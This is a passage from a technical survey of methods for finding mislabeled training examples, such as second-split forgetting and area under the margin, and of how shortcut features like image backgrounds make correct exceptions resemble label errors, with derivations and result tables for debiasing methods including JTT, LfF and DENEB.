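| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

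In the paper's results, SSFT beats the earlier measures only on Imagenette, although the paper describes it as better on every dataset. Cumulative confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy does clearly better on CIFAR-100. (For CIFAR-100, Maini and colleagues cut the learning rate on B to a tenth, which may have made the network forget less.) The stronger result, in the last column, is that ranking examples by FSLT and SSFT together matches or beats every other measure on all five datasets, so the second split adds information that the first run lacks.

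Whether that is worth the extra training depends on the task. Baygorrea and Gomes got AUCs between 0.977 and 0.999 by averaging the size of the network's error over only the first ten epochs.

A detector with a high AUC can also give an overseer many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the detector has an AUC of 0.94, and its scores for wrong and correct labels follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 800 of the wrong labels would also flag about 790 correct ones.

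SSFT's false alarms seem to do relatively little harm. When Maini and colleagues removed the earliest-forgotten examples from CIFAR-10, test accuracy improved if the data contained planted errors. Without planted errors, accuracy fell less than when they removed examples at random.

### Why the second split overturns wrong labels first

Split B contains many correctly labeled birds, and each one pushes the network away from answering "dog" for the mislabeled bird in A. If A has the only white camel in the dataset, nothing in B pushes the network's answer for the camel in any particular direction.

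Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input is the average vector of its group plus random noise, $x_i = \mu_g + z_i$, and the average vectors of different groups are at right angles. Split A contains one mislabeled member of a large group and one correctly labeled rare example. Split B contains only correctly labeled members of the large groups.

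After training on A, the classifier has weights $w_A$ that fit every label in A. Training on B adds a multiple of $y_j x_j$ to the weights for each example $j$ in B. An example in A keeps its assigned label as long as its score $a_i$ stays positive:

$$a_i(t) = y_i\, w_A \cdot x_i + \sum_{j \in B} \beta_j(t)\, y_i y_j\, (x_i \cdot x_j), \qquad \beta_j(t) \geq 0$$

The first term is positive because the classifier has fitted the label. For the mislabeled example, the members of its group in B have the opposite label, so $y_i y_j = -1$, and they resemble it, so $x_i \cdot x_j$ is positive on average. Training on them therefore lowers its score until the classifier returns to the true label. For the rare example, $x_i \cdot x_j$ averages zero for every example in B, so its score only drifts at random.

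According to the theorem, at some point during training on B, the classifier has very probably forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If training continues forever, the influence of A disappears. The classifier then gives the mislabeled example its true label, but its prediction for the rare example is no better than chance. SSFT therefore depends on the order in which the network forgets examples, since with enough training it can forget the rare ones too. Even with unlimited training, the network doesn't forget complex examples, provided that B contains others of their kind.

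The argument fails if B does not contradict the wrong label. In a simulation, Maini and colleagues put the wrong labels in rare groups instead of large ones, and the network forgot them about as slowly as correctly labeled rare examples. A white camel labeled "cow" could likewise go undetected. Systematic errors should also be harder to detect, although the detection experiments used only uniform errors. If annotators label 40% of birds "dog", B contains the same mistake and partly reinforces it.

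An overseer can reduce this risk by using checked labels for B. Maini and colleagues used real CIFAR-10 images as B and, as A, artificial images that two generative models had made and a classifier had labeled. Removing the images that were forgotten earliest raised test accuracy by up to 10% for the older generator and by less than 2% for the newer one, whose images were probably closer to real ones.

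### Planes on green and horses on blue

Maini and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10. Among the images it forgot earliest while training on the second split, they found correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. They concluded that the network had used the background as a shortcut, since most airplanes appear against the sky and most horses on grass.

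The linear classifier's formula suggests why these images look like labeling errors. It assumes that different groups have nothing in common, but a plane on green shares its background with the horses on grass in B. If a network relies on the background, $x_i \cdot x_j$ is positive even though the labels differ, so each of those horses lowers the plane's score, just as each correctly labeled bird lowers the score of the bird labeled "dog".

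Fast forgetting can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the example is an exception to a shortcut. Looking at the earliest-forgotten examples as a group can help an overseer tell which. A single correctly labeled plane on a green background is weak evidence, but a whole set of them suggests that the model is using the background as a shortcut. This works when a person can see the shortcut and check the labels.

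Simply counting forgetting events also picks up exceptions to shortcuts. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Pairs in which it does follow tend to share more words, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut. In the full training set, the average overlap was 0.33 for these pairs and 0.22 for the rest. Among the 63,390 pairs that a simple word-based model forgot at least once or never learned, the order was reversed, with averages of 0.26 and 0.30, so this group included more exceptions to the shortcut than a random sample would.

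Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then gave these examples more weight by training the language model BERT on all of MNLI and afterwards on the 63,390 forgotten pairs alone. The extra training raised accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs for which the shortcut often fails. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The same extra training on randomly chosen pairs gave only 63.6% on HANS. Some of the forgotten pairs may have had wrong labels, but deleting them all as errors would have removed the examples that produced this gain.

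### Learning rate and stability

SSFT's results depend on the learning rate for the second split. If the rate is very low, a large network can fit B without forgetting much of A, so almost all examples look alike. If it is too high, training can become unstable, and the network can forget correct answers along with wrong ones. Maini and colleagues found that rates similar to those for the first split worked well. An overseer could check the rate by planting some wrong labels in A, much as AUM uses threshold samples, and testing whether the network forgets them before most other examples.

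At suitable rates, SSFT was fairly stable. Its correlation between seeds was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for FSLT. Between two network designs, the correlation was only 0.63 overall but 0.85 for the examples that the networks forgot earliest, which are the ones an overseer would inspect. SSFT also kept working when Maini and colleagues replaced the usual training algorithm with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. With Adam, the network learned many right and wrong labels at the same time, and FSLT lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

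Ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) appears to depend more on the network. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image classifiers of different designs on retinal scans and measured how fast each one forgot each scan. These speeds had a correlation of 0.45 between runs of one design and 0.59 between runs of the other, but only 0.30 between the two designs. Daga and Ramu also tried showing the more easily forgotten images more often during training, and found no reliable gain over uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons. With three runs per method, they could have detected only differences of about four percentage points or more. Still, giving more weight to every example a network forgets is not a dependable remedy if the overseer does not know why the network forgets them.

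### Later tests and language models

Few independent tests of SSFT exist, partly because it needs a second round of training. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) left it out of a benchmark of difficulty measures for that reason. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) ran more than 200 experiments for *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*. They described SSFT but did not include it in their main comparison.

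The original evidence on language is limited. Maini and colleagues trained BERT on two splits of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They list ten sentences that BERT had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second split, and all ten had wrong labels. One was "Lacks depth", labeled "positive".

The closest test on large language models is by Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned models on data that included biased, toxic or harmful text, and then on safer text. In the second stage, the models forgot the unsafe examples more than the others, and the researchers used that difference to build a filter called ForgetFilter. They deliberately made the second dataset different from the first, whereas SSFT splits its data at random. ForgetFilter therefore finds examples that conflict with the safer text, whether or not they are mislabeled.

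*T-MARS* (2023), which adapted SSFT to images with captions from the web, also found that the choice of second dataset strongly affects which examples a model forgets. The amount of further training matters too. According to *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), a language model can be trained on an entire test set 12 times and, after training on enough other text, score no better on it than a model that was never trained on it. Forgetting on that scale removes correct answers too, so an overseer would have to measure forgetting early and compare examples with each other.

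A newer method avoids the second split. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* examines which parameters an example's gradient would change, ignoring the gradient's size. It flags the example if this pattern looks more typical of another class when the example is given that class's label. After networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels in a human-labeled version of CIFAR-10, the pattern still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss. It also outperformed the other measures computed from the final model in nine tests on text. Checking 5,000 images took less than half a minute. The method could still mistake a camel on grass for a mislabeled cow if the network represents both mainly by their background.

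## Why examples that contradict a shortcut are flagged as wrong labels

A correctly labeled image of a camel on grass or a plane on a green background can have the same low margins and early forgetting as a mislabeled one. The calculation below shows why, using a linear model with two features. It is adapted from a proof about neural networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026).

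### The first training step with two features

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for "cow" and $-1$ for "camel". The true feature is the animal's shape, with $t = +1$ for a cow and $t = -1$ for a camel. The shortcut is the background, with $s = +1$ for grass and $s = -1$ for desert, and it points to the correct answer in a fraction $a$ of the photographs. The features have strengths $b_c$ and $b_s$. The model computes one score, which stands for the "cow" logit minus the "camel" logit:

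$$f = w_c\sqrt{b_c}\,t + w_s\sqrt{b_s}\,s$$

The margin is then $y f$. (The square roots are there because a feature's size counts twice, once when training sets its weight and again when the model uses that weight.)

1. Both weights start at zero, so every score is zero. With cross-entropy loss, each example then pushes the weights toward its own label with a force proportional to its features.
2. The first step therefore makes each weight proportional to the average of $y$ times the feature. If all labels are correct, this average is $\sqrt{b_c}$ for the shape. For the background, $y$ and $s$ agree in a fraction $a$ of the examples and disagree in the rest, so the average is $\sqrt{b_s}(2a-1)$.
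3. Putting these weights into the score gives $f \propto b_c t + b_s(2a-1)s$.

Multiplying by a correct label gives the margins:

$$\text{bias-aligned: } b_c + b_s(2a-1) \qquad \text{bias-conflicting: } b_c - b_s(2a-1)$$

A wrong label reverses the sign. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong at random, both averages in step 2 shrink to $1-2e$ times their original size. All the margins shrink by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

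With $b_c = 2$, $b_s = 3$ and $a = 0.95$, the shortcut contributes $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$, and the four kinds of example get these margins:

| Photograph | Label | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | "cow" (correct) | 2 + 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Camel on grass | "camel" (correct) | 2 − 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Cow on grass | "camel" (wrong) | −(2 + 2.7) | −4.7 |
| Camel on grass | "cow" (wrong) | −(2 − 2.7) | +0.7 |

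The correctly labeled camel has a negative margin because the background outweighs its shape. This happens whenever $b_s(2a-1) > b_c$. For these strengths, the condition holds when the shortcut is right in more than 83% of the photographs. It never holds if the shortcut is no stronger than the true feature, however often the two agree.

The camel labeled "cow" has a positive margin, so a search for negative margins misses it. The search does worse when errors are systematic. Suppose the annotator also relies on the background and mislabels half of the bias-conflicting photographs, or 2.5% of the whole set. The same calculation then gives margins of −0.95 for the remaining correctly labeled exceptions and +0.95 for the wrong labels. The search would flag every correctly labeled exception and none of the errors.

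Jo and colleagues study a related case, subgroup-concentrated label noise, where only examples from minority subgroups have wrong labels. In this case, a method that corrects labels using an example's nearest neighbors did much worse on the hardest subgroup, even when the overall error rate was moderate. Neighbors can share the shortcut too. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that two networks represent as similar because of their backgrounds, even though the birds look quite different.

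### Why a lower cut-off is not a safe rule

In the table, a cut-off of −2 would flag the mislabeled cow but not the camel. The shortcut lowers both margins by 2.7, so the distance between them, $2b_c$, depends only on the true feature. But an overseer doesn't know $b_c$, which varies between photographs.

Fazla and Hashemi extend the calculation to examples with features of different strengths. If most photographs are typical, a correctly labeled one with a shape $u$ times as distinct as usual and a background $v$ times as distinct has a margin of $2u + 2.7v$ if it is bias-aligned and $2u - 2.7v$ if it is bias-conflicting. A camel half hidden behind a bush in a bright green field, with $u = 0.25$ and $v = 1.5$, has a margin of −3.55. A mislabeled cow in a blurry photograph, with $u = v = 0.5$, has a margin of −2.35, so any cut-off that flags the cow also flags the camel.

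Variation can also keep an exception from being flagged. For example, a camel with an unusually clear profile, with $u = 1.5$ and $v = 1$, has a margin of +0.3. A margin filter therefore mostly removes the exceptions with the faintest true features and the strongest shortcuts.

### What Theorem 1 proves about neural networks

Fazla and Hashemi's Theorem 1 gives the same result for a neural network under these assumptions:

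- The network is so wide that its measure of similarity between two examples stays fixed during training. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.
- Its average output over random starting parameters is zero.
- It processes the true feature and the shortcut with separate sets of parameters and adds the results.
- The shortcut agrees with the label in more than half of the examples, and each feature has the same strength in every example.

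If $b_s(2a-1) > b_c$, then for a period at the start of training the expected margin is positive for every bias-aligned example and negative for every bias-conflicting one. The loss at the expected margin is then below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for bias-aligned examples and above it for bias-conflicting ones, where $\log 2$ is the loss of a network that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. The theorem covers only correct labels and doesn't give the length of this period.

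From this, Fazla and Hashemi argue that the shortcut dominates any score that rises with an example's loss during training. Their list includes the current loss, the average loss, AUM and EL2N, which measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the assigned label. A single score of this kind can't show whether the bird or the background made an image difficult. The theorem supports this for the start of training. That it holds for the rest is an argument from the theorem and from experiments. (Their remedy, which scores the two features separately, belongs with the tests in the next section.)

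In one of their experiments, they applied a strict filter on such a score by training networks on only the 10% of Waterbirds images with the lowest EL2N scores, which are the images whose labels the network's predictions matched most closely. Average accuracy was 93.9%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 39.9%, compared with 62.2% for networks trained on a random 10% and 81.2% for those trained on the full dataset.

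Keeping the 10% of examples with the highest scores raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1% on Waterbirds. In UrbanCars-B, the task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the background is again the shortcut. The same rule gave 28.5% there, compared with 66.0% for the full dataset, so a high score doesn't reliably indicate a useful exception either.

### Simplicity bias and the order of learning

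The condition in the theorem depends on the shortcut being stronger, which in practice means easier to learn. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters by swapping the roles of two features. The MNIST digits were colored so that color and digit matched in 99% of the training images. On test images where color and digit were unrelated, a network trained to name the digit was right 50.3% of the time, whereas one trained on data without the correlation reached 96.4%. When the task was to name the color, with the digit as the potential shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it hurt accuracy only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the answer.

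When the shortcut was the easier feature, the training loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it started to fall. When the shortcut was the harder feature, the losses on the two groups were almost indistinguishable.

The two-feature model shows the same pattern if training continues in very small steps with correct labels. With the strengths used above, the exceptions' margin falls to about −0.17, then rises as the gradients of the bias-aligned examples shrink. It becomes positive only once the network assigns about 95% probability to the correct labels of bias-aligned examples.

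*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., 2024) derives formulas for the whole course of training of a linear classifier that sees each example once. In the paper's example, the shortcut alone was enough to classify 90% of the data. The classifier first aligned with the shortcut, then moved away from it toward the true rule, about 160 times more slowly according to the formulas.

In the linear model, more training would separate a mislabeled cow on grass from the camel, because the model cannot memorize the wrong label and the cow's margin always stays negative. A deep network does memorize wrong labels, so more training helps only if the network learns the true feature first. AUM's early stop limits memorization, but it also gives more weight to the period when exceptions have negative margins.

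### Noise filters that discard exceptions

Ahn and Yun tested this on data with both a shortcut and randomly replaced labels. They ran AUM and several other methods for removing wrong labels, including Co-teaching, DivideMix and f-DivideMix, then counted the examples that remained. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other. DivideMix splits the data by loss and treats the high-loss part as unlabeled, while f-DivideMix splits the data using the network's internal features.

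Almost all of the methods cut the number of wrong labels from nearly 5,000 to near zero, so they worked by the usual standard, but they also discarded the bias-conflicting examples.

Ahn and Yun then repeated the runs with the loss on every bias-conflicting example multiplied by 50. The filters still removed the wrong labels but now kept the exceptions. The two-feature model suggests that the exceptions had looked like errors because there were too few of them to offset the shortcut. With 1% exceptions and the strengths used earlier, a correctly labeled exception has a margin of −0.94 and a mislabeled bias-aligned example has −4.94. Multiplying the exceptions' weight by 50 reduces the shortcut's contribution from 2.94 to 0.99, which raises the margins to +1.01 and −2.99.

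This can't be a remedy by itself, because it requires knowing which examples are exceptions. But it suggests that an overseer should counter the shortcut before filtering labels, as Ahn and Yun do in their method.

### How LfF and JTT find exceptions

Methods that counter a shortcut without knowing what it is usually look for examples that a first network fails on. Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to learn the shortcut. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy

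$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^q}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the assigned label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by $p_y^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.96 for a label with a probability of 0.95 and 0.12 for one with a probability of 0.05. The first network therefore learns mostly from examples it already finds easy.

The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight

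$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D}$$

where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the losses of the first (biased) and second (debiased) networks on that example. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the weight behaves:

| Photograph | Label | Biased network's probability for the label | Debiased network's probability for the label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel in desert | "camel" (correct) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
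| Camel on grass | "camel" (correct) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Cow on grass | "camel" (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same cow, partly memorized | "camel" (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The camel on grass gets about four times the weight of the camel in the desert, as intended. The mislabeled cow also gets a high weight, which rises further as the second network starts to memorize it.

LfF works well when the labels are correct. It raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on colored digits where 99.5% of the images were bias-aligned. Even then, the first network learns the shortcut imperfectly. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) point out that images that contradict the shortcut act as noisy examples for this network. When they instead trained it on labels for the shortcut itself, the weights better separated these images from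 the ones that follow the shortcut, and the second network became more accurate.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed, is simpler:

1. Train a network for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on data in which each error-set example appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

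On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. But the error set only roughly identifies the exceptions to the shortcut. It contained 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. On three other datasets, the worst group made up between 2.2% and 9.4% of the error set. By the paper's figures, about half of the Waterbirds error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class.

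When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in JTT's error set with a random image of the same bird type and background, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JTT needs the right mixture of groups in the error set, but which examples represent each group hardly matters. The error set is therefore weak evidence about whether any single disputed label is correct.

JTT also depends on a small validation set with known backgrounds. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

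### What wrong labels do to these methods

The earlier example has 10,000 photographs in two classes, with 5% exceptions, 5% wrong labels and a network that follows the shortcut perfectly. If all labels were correct, the error set would contain only the 500 exceptions. Repeating them 20 times would give 10,000 copies against 9,500 bias-aligned photographs, so the background would no longer predict the label.

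Including the wrong labels increases the error set to 950 photographs, half of them mislabeled. After the same repetition, about a third of the training copies have wrong labels, and the label agrees with the background in only 32% of all copies. The second network could learn the shortcut in reverse. Repeating the error set nine or ten times would restore the balance, but a quarter of the copies would still have wrong labels.

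When Ahn and Yun added wrong labels and kept the published settings, LfF on colored digits and JTT on Waterbirds both came to perform worse than ordinary training as the share of wrong labels rose. The weights that LfF gave to correctly labeled exceptions overlapped with those it gave to mislabeled bias-aligned examples.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also found that making 10% of the labels wrong was enough to impair methods that emphasize high-loss examples, on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs. The paper proves for a simple linear model that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole.

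In a second comparison, Ahn and Yun tuned every method on a held-out part of the same flawed data. The table gives accuracy on test images where the shortcut is uninformative. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is an image distortion such as blur. The headings give the percentages of exceptions and of labels replaced at random.

| Method | Colored digits, 1% and 10% | Colored digits, 5% and 50% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% and 10% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% and 50% |
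|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| AUM | 23.9% | 49.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| Co-teaching | 41.9% | 76.6% | 25.1% | 26.8% |
| LfF | 29.9% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% |

AUM and LfF treat hard-to-fit examples in opposite ways, but both did worse than ordinary training in all four settings. Some of the differences on Corrupted CIFAR-10 were small.

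JTT's results on colored digits are an exception. Tuning the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions may have helped. The number of classes may matter too. With two classes, a wrong label on a bias-aligned image is always the other class. With ten digits, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers and partly cancel out, while the correctly labeled images that contradict the shortcut still consistently pair each shape with its digit. Systematic errors would not cancel this way, but Ahn and Yun tested only random ones.

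## Tests that separate wrong labels from exceptions to a shortcut

A network that relies on the background predicts "cow" for both the correctly labeled camel on grass and the cow mislabeled "camel", so scores that compare its prediction with the label don't distinguish them. But the cow's shape and background both indicate "cow", while the camel's indicate different animals. An overseer can therefore train a network to rely on the shortcut and measure its confidence in each prediction, ignoring the label.

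In the earlier model with two features, the "cow" score minus the "camel" score was 4.7 for a cow on grass and 0.7 for a camel on grass. Taken as differences between logits, these give "cow" probabilities of 0.991 and 0.668. The entropies of the two predictions are:

$$H_{\text{cow}} = -0.991 \log 0.991 - 0.009 \log 0.009 \approx 0.05$$

$$H_{\text{camel}} = -0.668 \log 0.668 - 0.332 \log 0.332 \approx 0.64$$

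The maximum entropy for two classes is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the network's prediction is almost certain for the cow and nearly evenly split for the camel. The formula doesn't use the assigned label. If the network confidently predicts a class other than the assigned one, the label is probably wrong, whereas a divided prediction suggests an exception to the shortcut.

This test can fail in two ways. A network that used only the background would be equally confident about both photographs, so the test needs a network that relies heavily but not completely on the shortcut. Variation between photographs can also reverse the expected order of their entropies. The camel half hidden behind a bush in a bright green field, on which the margin cut-off also failed, has an entropy of 0.13, while the blurry mislabeled cow has 0.30.

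### The three steps of DENEB

Ahn and Yun built a training method on this idea and called it DENEB, for "denoising after entropy-based debiasing". It has three steps:

1. Train a biased network. After a few ordinary epochs, fit a mixture of bell curves to the losses at the start of each epoch, and train only on examples that probably belong to the low-loss group.
2. Compute the entropy $H$ of this network's prediction for every example, including those it didn't train on. Give each example a sampling probability proportional to its entropy, $P_i = H_i / \sum_j H_j$.
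3. Train a new network on batches drawn with these probabilities, using an existing method for limiting the effect of wrong labels.

Most examples in the low-loss group are correctly labeled and bias-aligned. Step 1 therefore leaves out both the mislabeled cow and the camel on grass. The network still classifies the cow confidently, however, because it has trained on many similar cows.

If 5% of the examples were exceptions, step 2 would raise their share of each batch to about 39%, given the entropies above. If instead 5% of the labels were wrong at random, about 5% of each batch would still be mislabeled. With the same random errors, JTT's error set produced a training set in which about a third of the copies had wrong labels.

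For step 3, Ahn and Yun got the best results with generalized cross-entropy (GCE), the loss that LfF uses to make its first network biased. GCE gives low weight to examples whose labels are unlikely under the network's predictions. In the original data, this suppresses exceptions as well as wrong labels. After the resampling, exceptions are common enough for the network to learn them, while the wrong labels remain unlikely.

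The table shows accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs. BAR contains photographs of actions such as climbing, and the shortcut is the setting. BFFHQ contains faces to classify by gender, and the shortcut is age.

| Dataset | Exceptions | Labels replaced at random | Ordinary training | GCE alone | DENEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.24% | 19.52% | 91.81% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.13% | 73.45% | 94.55% |
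| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.43% | 24.96% | 26.05% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.86% | 30.72% | 35.32% |
| BAR | Few | 10% | 54.37% | 56.39% | 62.30% |
| BFFHQ | Few | 10% | 71.38% | 68.45% | 75.24% |

The gain on colored digits is very large, but the gain of 0.62 points in the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 setting is no larger than the variation between runs. This may be because the biased network relied almost entirely on the distortion in that setting, which would give exceptions and other images similar entropies. DENEB assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. On the colored digits, it took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

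### Why the order of the steps matters

An overseer who removes suspected errors first will lose most of the exceptions, and later resampling can't bring them back. In the first row of the table, GCE alone scored about 20 points below ordinary training, but the same loss after entropy-based resampling scored more than 50 points above it.

Emphasizing exceptions first doesn't help if the method finds them by their loss, because it then emphasizes wrong labels too. Ahn and Yun tested this on colored digits by pairing DENEB's resampling and other methods for countering shortcuts with several methods for handling wrong labels, always in DENEB's order. DENEB's resampling did best with every wrong-label method.

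### When wrong labels have high entropy

Li and colleagues found that the entropy of mislabeled images often stayed high during training, which seems to contradict DENEB's assumption that mislabeled bias-aligned images have low entropy. Entropy probably stayed high because Li's network trained on the wrong labels. As a network goes from predicting "cow" to memorizing the wrong label "camel", it passes through a stage where it gives both answers similar probabilities. Entropy therefore helps identify exceptions only if the network has not started to fit the wrong labels.

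Oh and colleagues made this a design requirement for their entropy-based method, END. Their first network minimizes $2 - 2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the assigned label. If that probability is 0.01, the gradient on the label's logit is about 0.02 in size, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy, so the network hardly learns from labels to which it assigns low probability. It therefore also learns little from exceptions and can make overconfident predictions on them. To prevent this overconfidence, END penalizes low entropy and averages the predictions of several versions of the network saved during training.

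They also proved that, for a simple linear model with many features, most of the highest-entropy examples have features that point away from their true class. Under the theorem's assumptions, wrong labels are no more common among these examples than in the whole dataset.

END then trains a second network with extra copies of the high-entropy examples. On Waterbirds with 30% of the labels flipped at random, its worst-group accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training and 2.7% for JTT. Without the flipped labels, JTT was slightly better (84.6% against 82.8%). At most 30% of the examples that END selected were exceptions, compared with 5% of the full dataset. That was enough to improve training, but high entropy is still weak evidence that any particular image is an exception.

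### When the errors are concentrated among exceptions

Both sets of image experiments used uniform errors. Suppose instead that the annotator mislabels half of the exceptions, as in the earlier example of systematic errors. Entropy still identifies the exceptions, but with the entropies used above, resampling would raise the share of wrong labels from 2.5% of the data to about 20% of each batch. Half of the camels on grass in those batches would be labeled "cow", so the later step for handling wrong labels would have no majority label to use.

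Jo and colleagues tested errors of this kind on Waterbirds. As the share of wrong labels in the minority groups rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of a method that corrects labels using nearest neighbors fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Their own method, POTER, still reached 78.3% at 60%. It gives more weight to training images that resemble checked images of exceptions with the same label. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" looks unlike the checked waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

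Unlike entropy, this comparison depends on the disputed label. It works because someone has already verified the labels and backgrounds of the reference images. When most labels in a small group are wrong, the training data alone can't show which labels to trust.

### Scoring the shortcut and the true feature separately

Fazla and Hashemi give every example two difficulty scores, one for the shortcut and one for the true feature. They call the pair the two-stage cumulative sample loss.

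The first network learns the shortcut. After each epoch, every example gets a new weight of $\exp(-\ell/m)$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $m$ is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007. The network soon learns almost only from examples that follow the shortcut.

The second network then trains with the first one frozen. For each class, the loss uses the sum of the second network's logit and the logarithm of the first network's probability:

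$$\ell\big(y,\; f_c(x) + \log f_s(x)\big)$$

Here $f_s$ is the first network and $f_c$ is the second. Suppose the first network gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 for a camel in the desert and 0.05 for one on grass. Its prediction for the desert photograph is already almost correct, so the second network learns little from that photograph. For the camel on grass, the second network must raise the "camel" logit above the "cow" logit by $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ just to make the two answers equally likely. The background can't provide this difference, so the second network has to learn from the animal's shape.

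The shortcut score is the first network's loss averaged over its training. The true-feature score is the second network's loss averaged the same way, excluding the first network's contribution. To check the scores, Fazla and Hashemi trained other networks on Waterbirds images containing only the bird. For the 100 images with the highest true-feature scores, the scores closely matched those networks' losses, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 (1 would mean the two sets of values were proportional).

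Their main experiments added no wrong labels, although Waterbirds already contains some mislabeled images, as Jo and colleagues note. Both scores use the assigned label, so a wrong label would affect them. If the second network learns the animal's shape and does not memorize individual labels, the scores should follow this pattern:

| Photograph | Label | Shortcut score | True-feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
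| Camel in desert | "camel" (correct) | Low | Low |
| Camel on grass | "camel" (correct) | High | Low |
| Cow on grass | "camel" (wrong) | High | High |
| Camel on grass | "cow" (wrong) | Low | High |

The two scores together could therefore separate the mislabeled cow from the correctly labeled camel. They could also flag the camel labeled "cow", which a search for disagreements misses. But a correctly labeled camel with an indistinct shape would have a high true-feature score too. Even at its best, the method leaves the overseer to tell hard examples from wrong labels, which is the same problem AUM has when there is no shortcut.

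Wrong labels would also interfere with the second network's training. A cow on grass labeled "camel" affects training as strongly as a real camel on grass, but it teaches the network to associate a cow's shape with "camel". If the network trains long enough to memorize that label, the loss on that image falls, and the only evidence left in the average comes from earlier epochs.

Fazla and Hashemi build a small training set by selecting at random from the examples with high shortcut scores, adding others only if there is room. Training on 10% of the Waterbirds training images, chosen this way, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on the full training set. On UrbanCars-B, the figures were 84.3% and 66.0%.

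The same rule would work badly with wrong labels. In the example with 10,000 photographs, 5% exceptions and 5% wrong labels, 950 photographs would have high shortcut scores, and half of those would be mislabeled. A selection of 1,000 would include all 950, so nearly half of the new training set would have wrong labels. An overseer could reduce that share by choosing only photographs that also have low true-feature scores, but the published experiments did not test this.

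### Clustering the network's early outputs

A shortcut can be visible in a network's outputs after only one or two epochs. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), analyzes a two-layer network at this stage, when it behaves almost like a linear model. A background's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared strength and to how many more examples of one class have it than of the other. If 4,750 cows and 250 camels appear on grass, the difference is 4,500. They prove that the outputs separate nearly all the bias-aligned examples in a class from the bias-conflicting ones when this difference is large enough compared with the noise in the data.

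Their method, SPARE, uses this result as follows:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs, or a few more if it starts from scratch.
2. Within each labeled class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. Choose the number of clusters by checking how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the next one.
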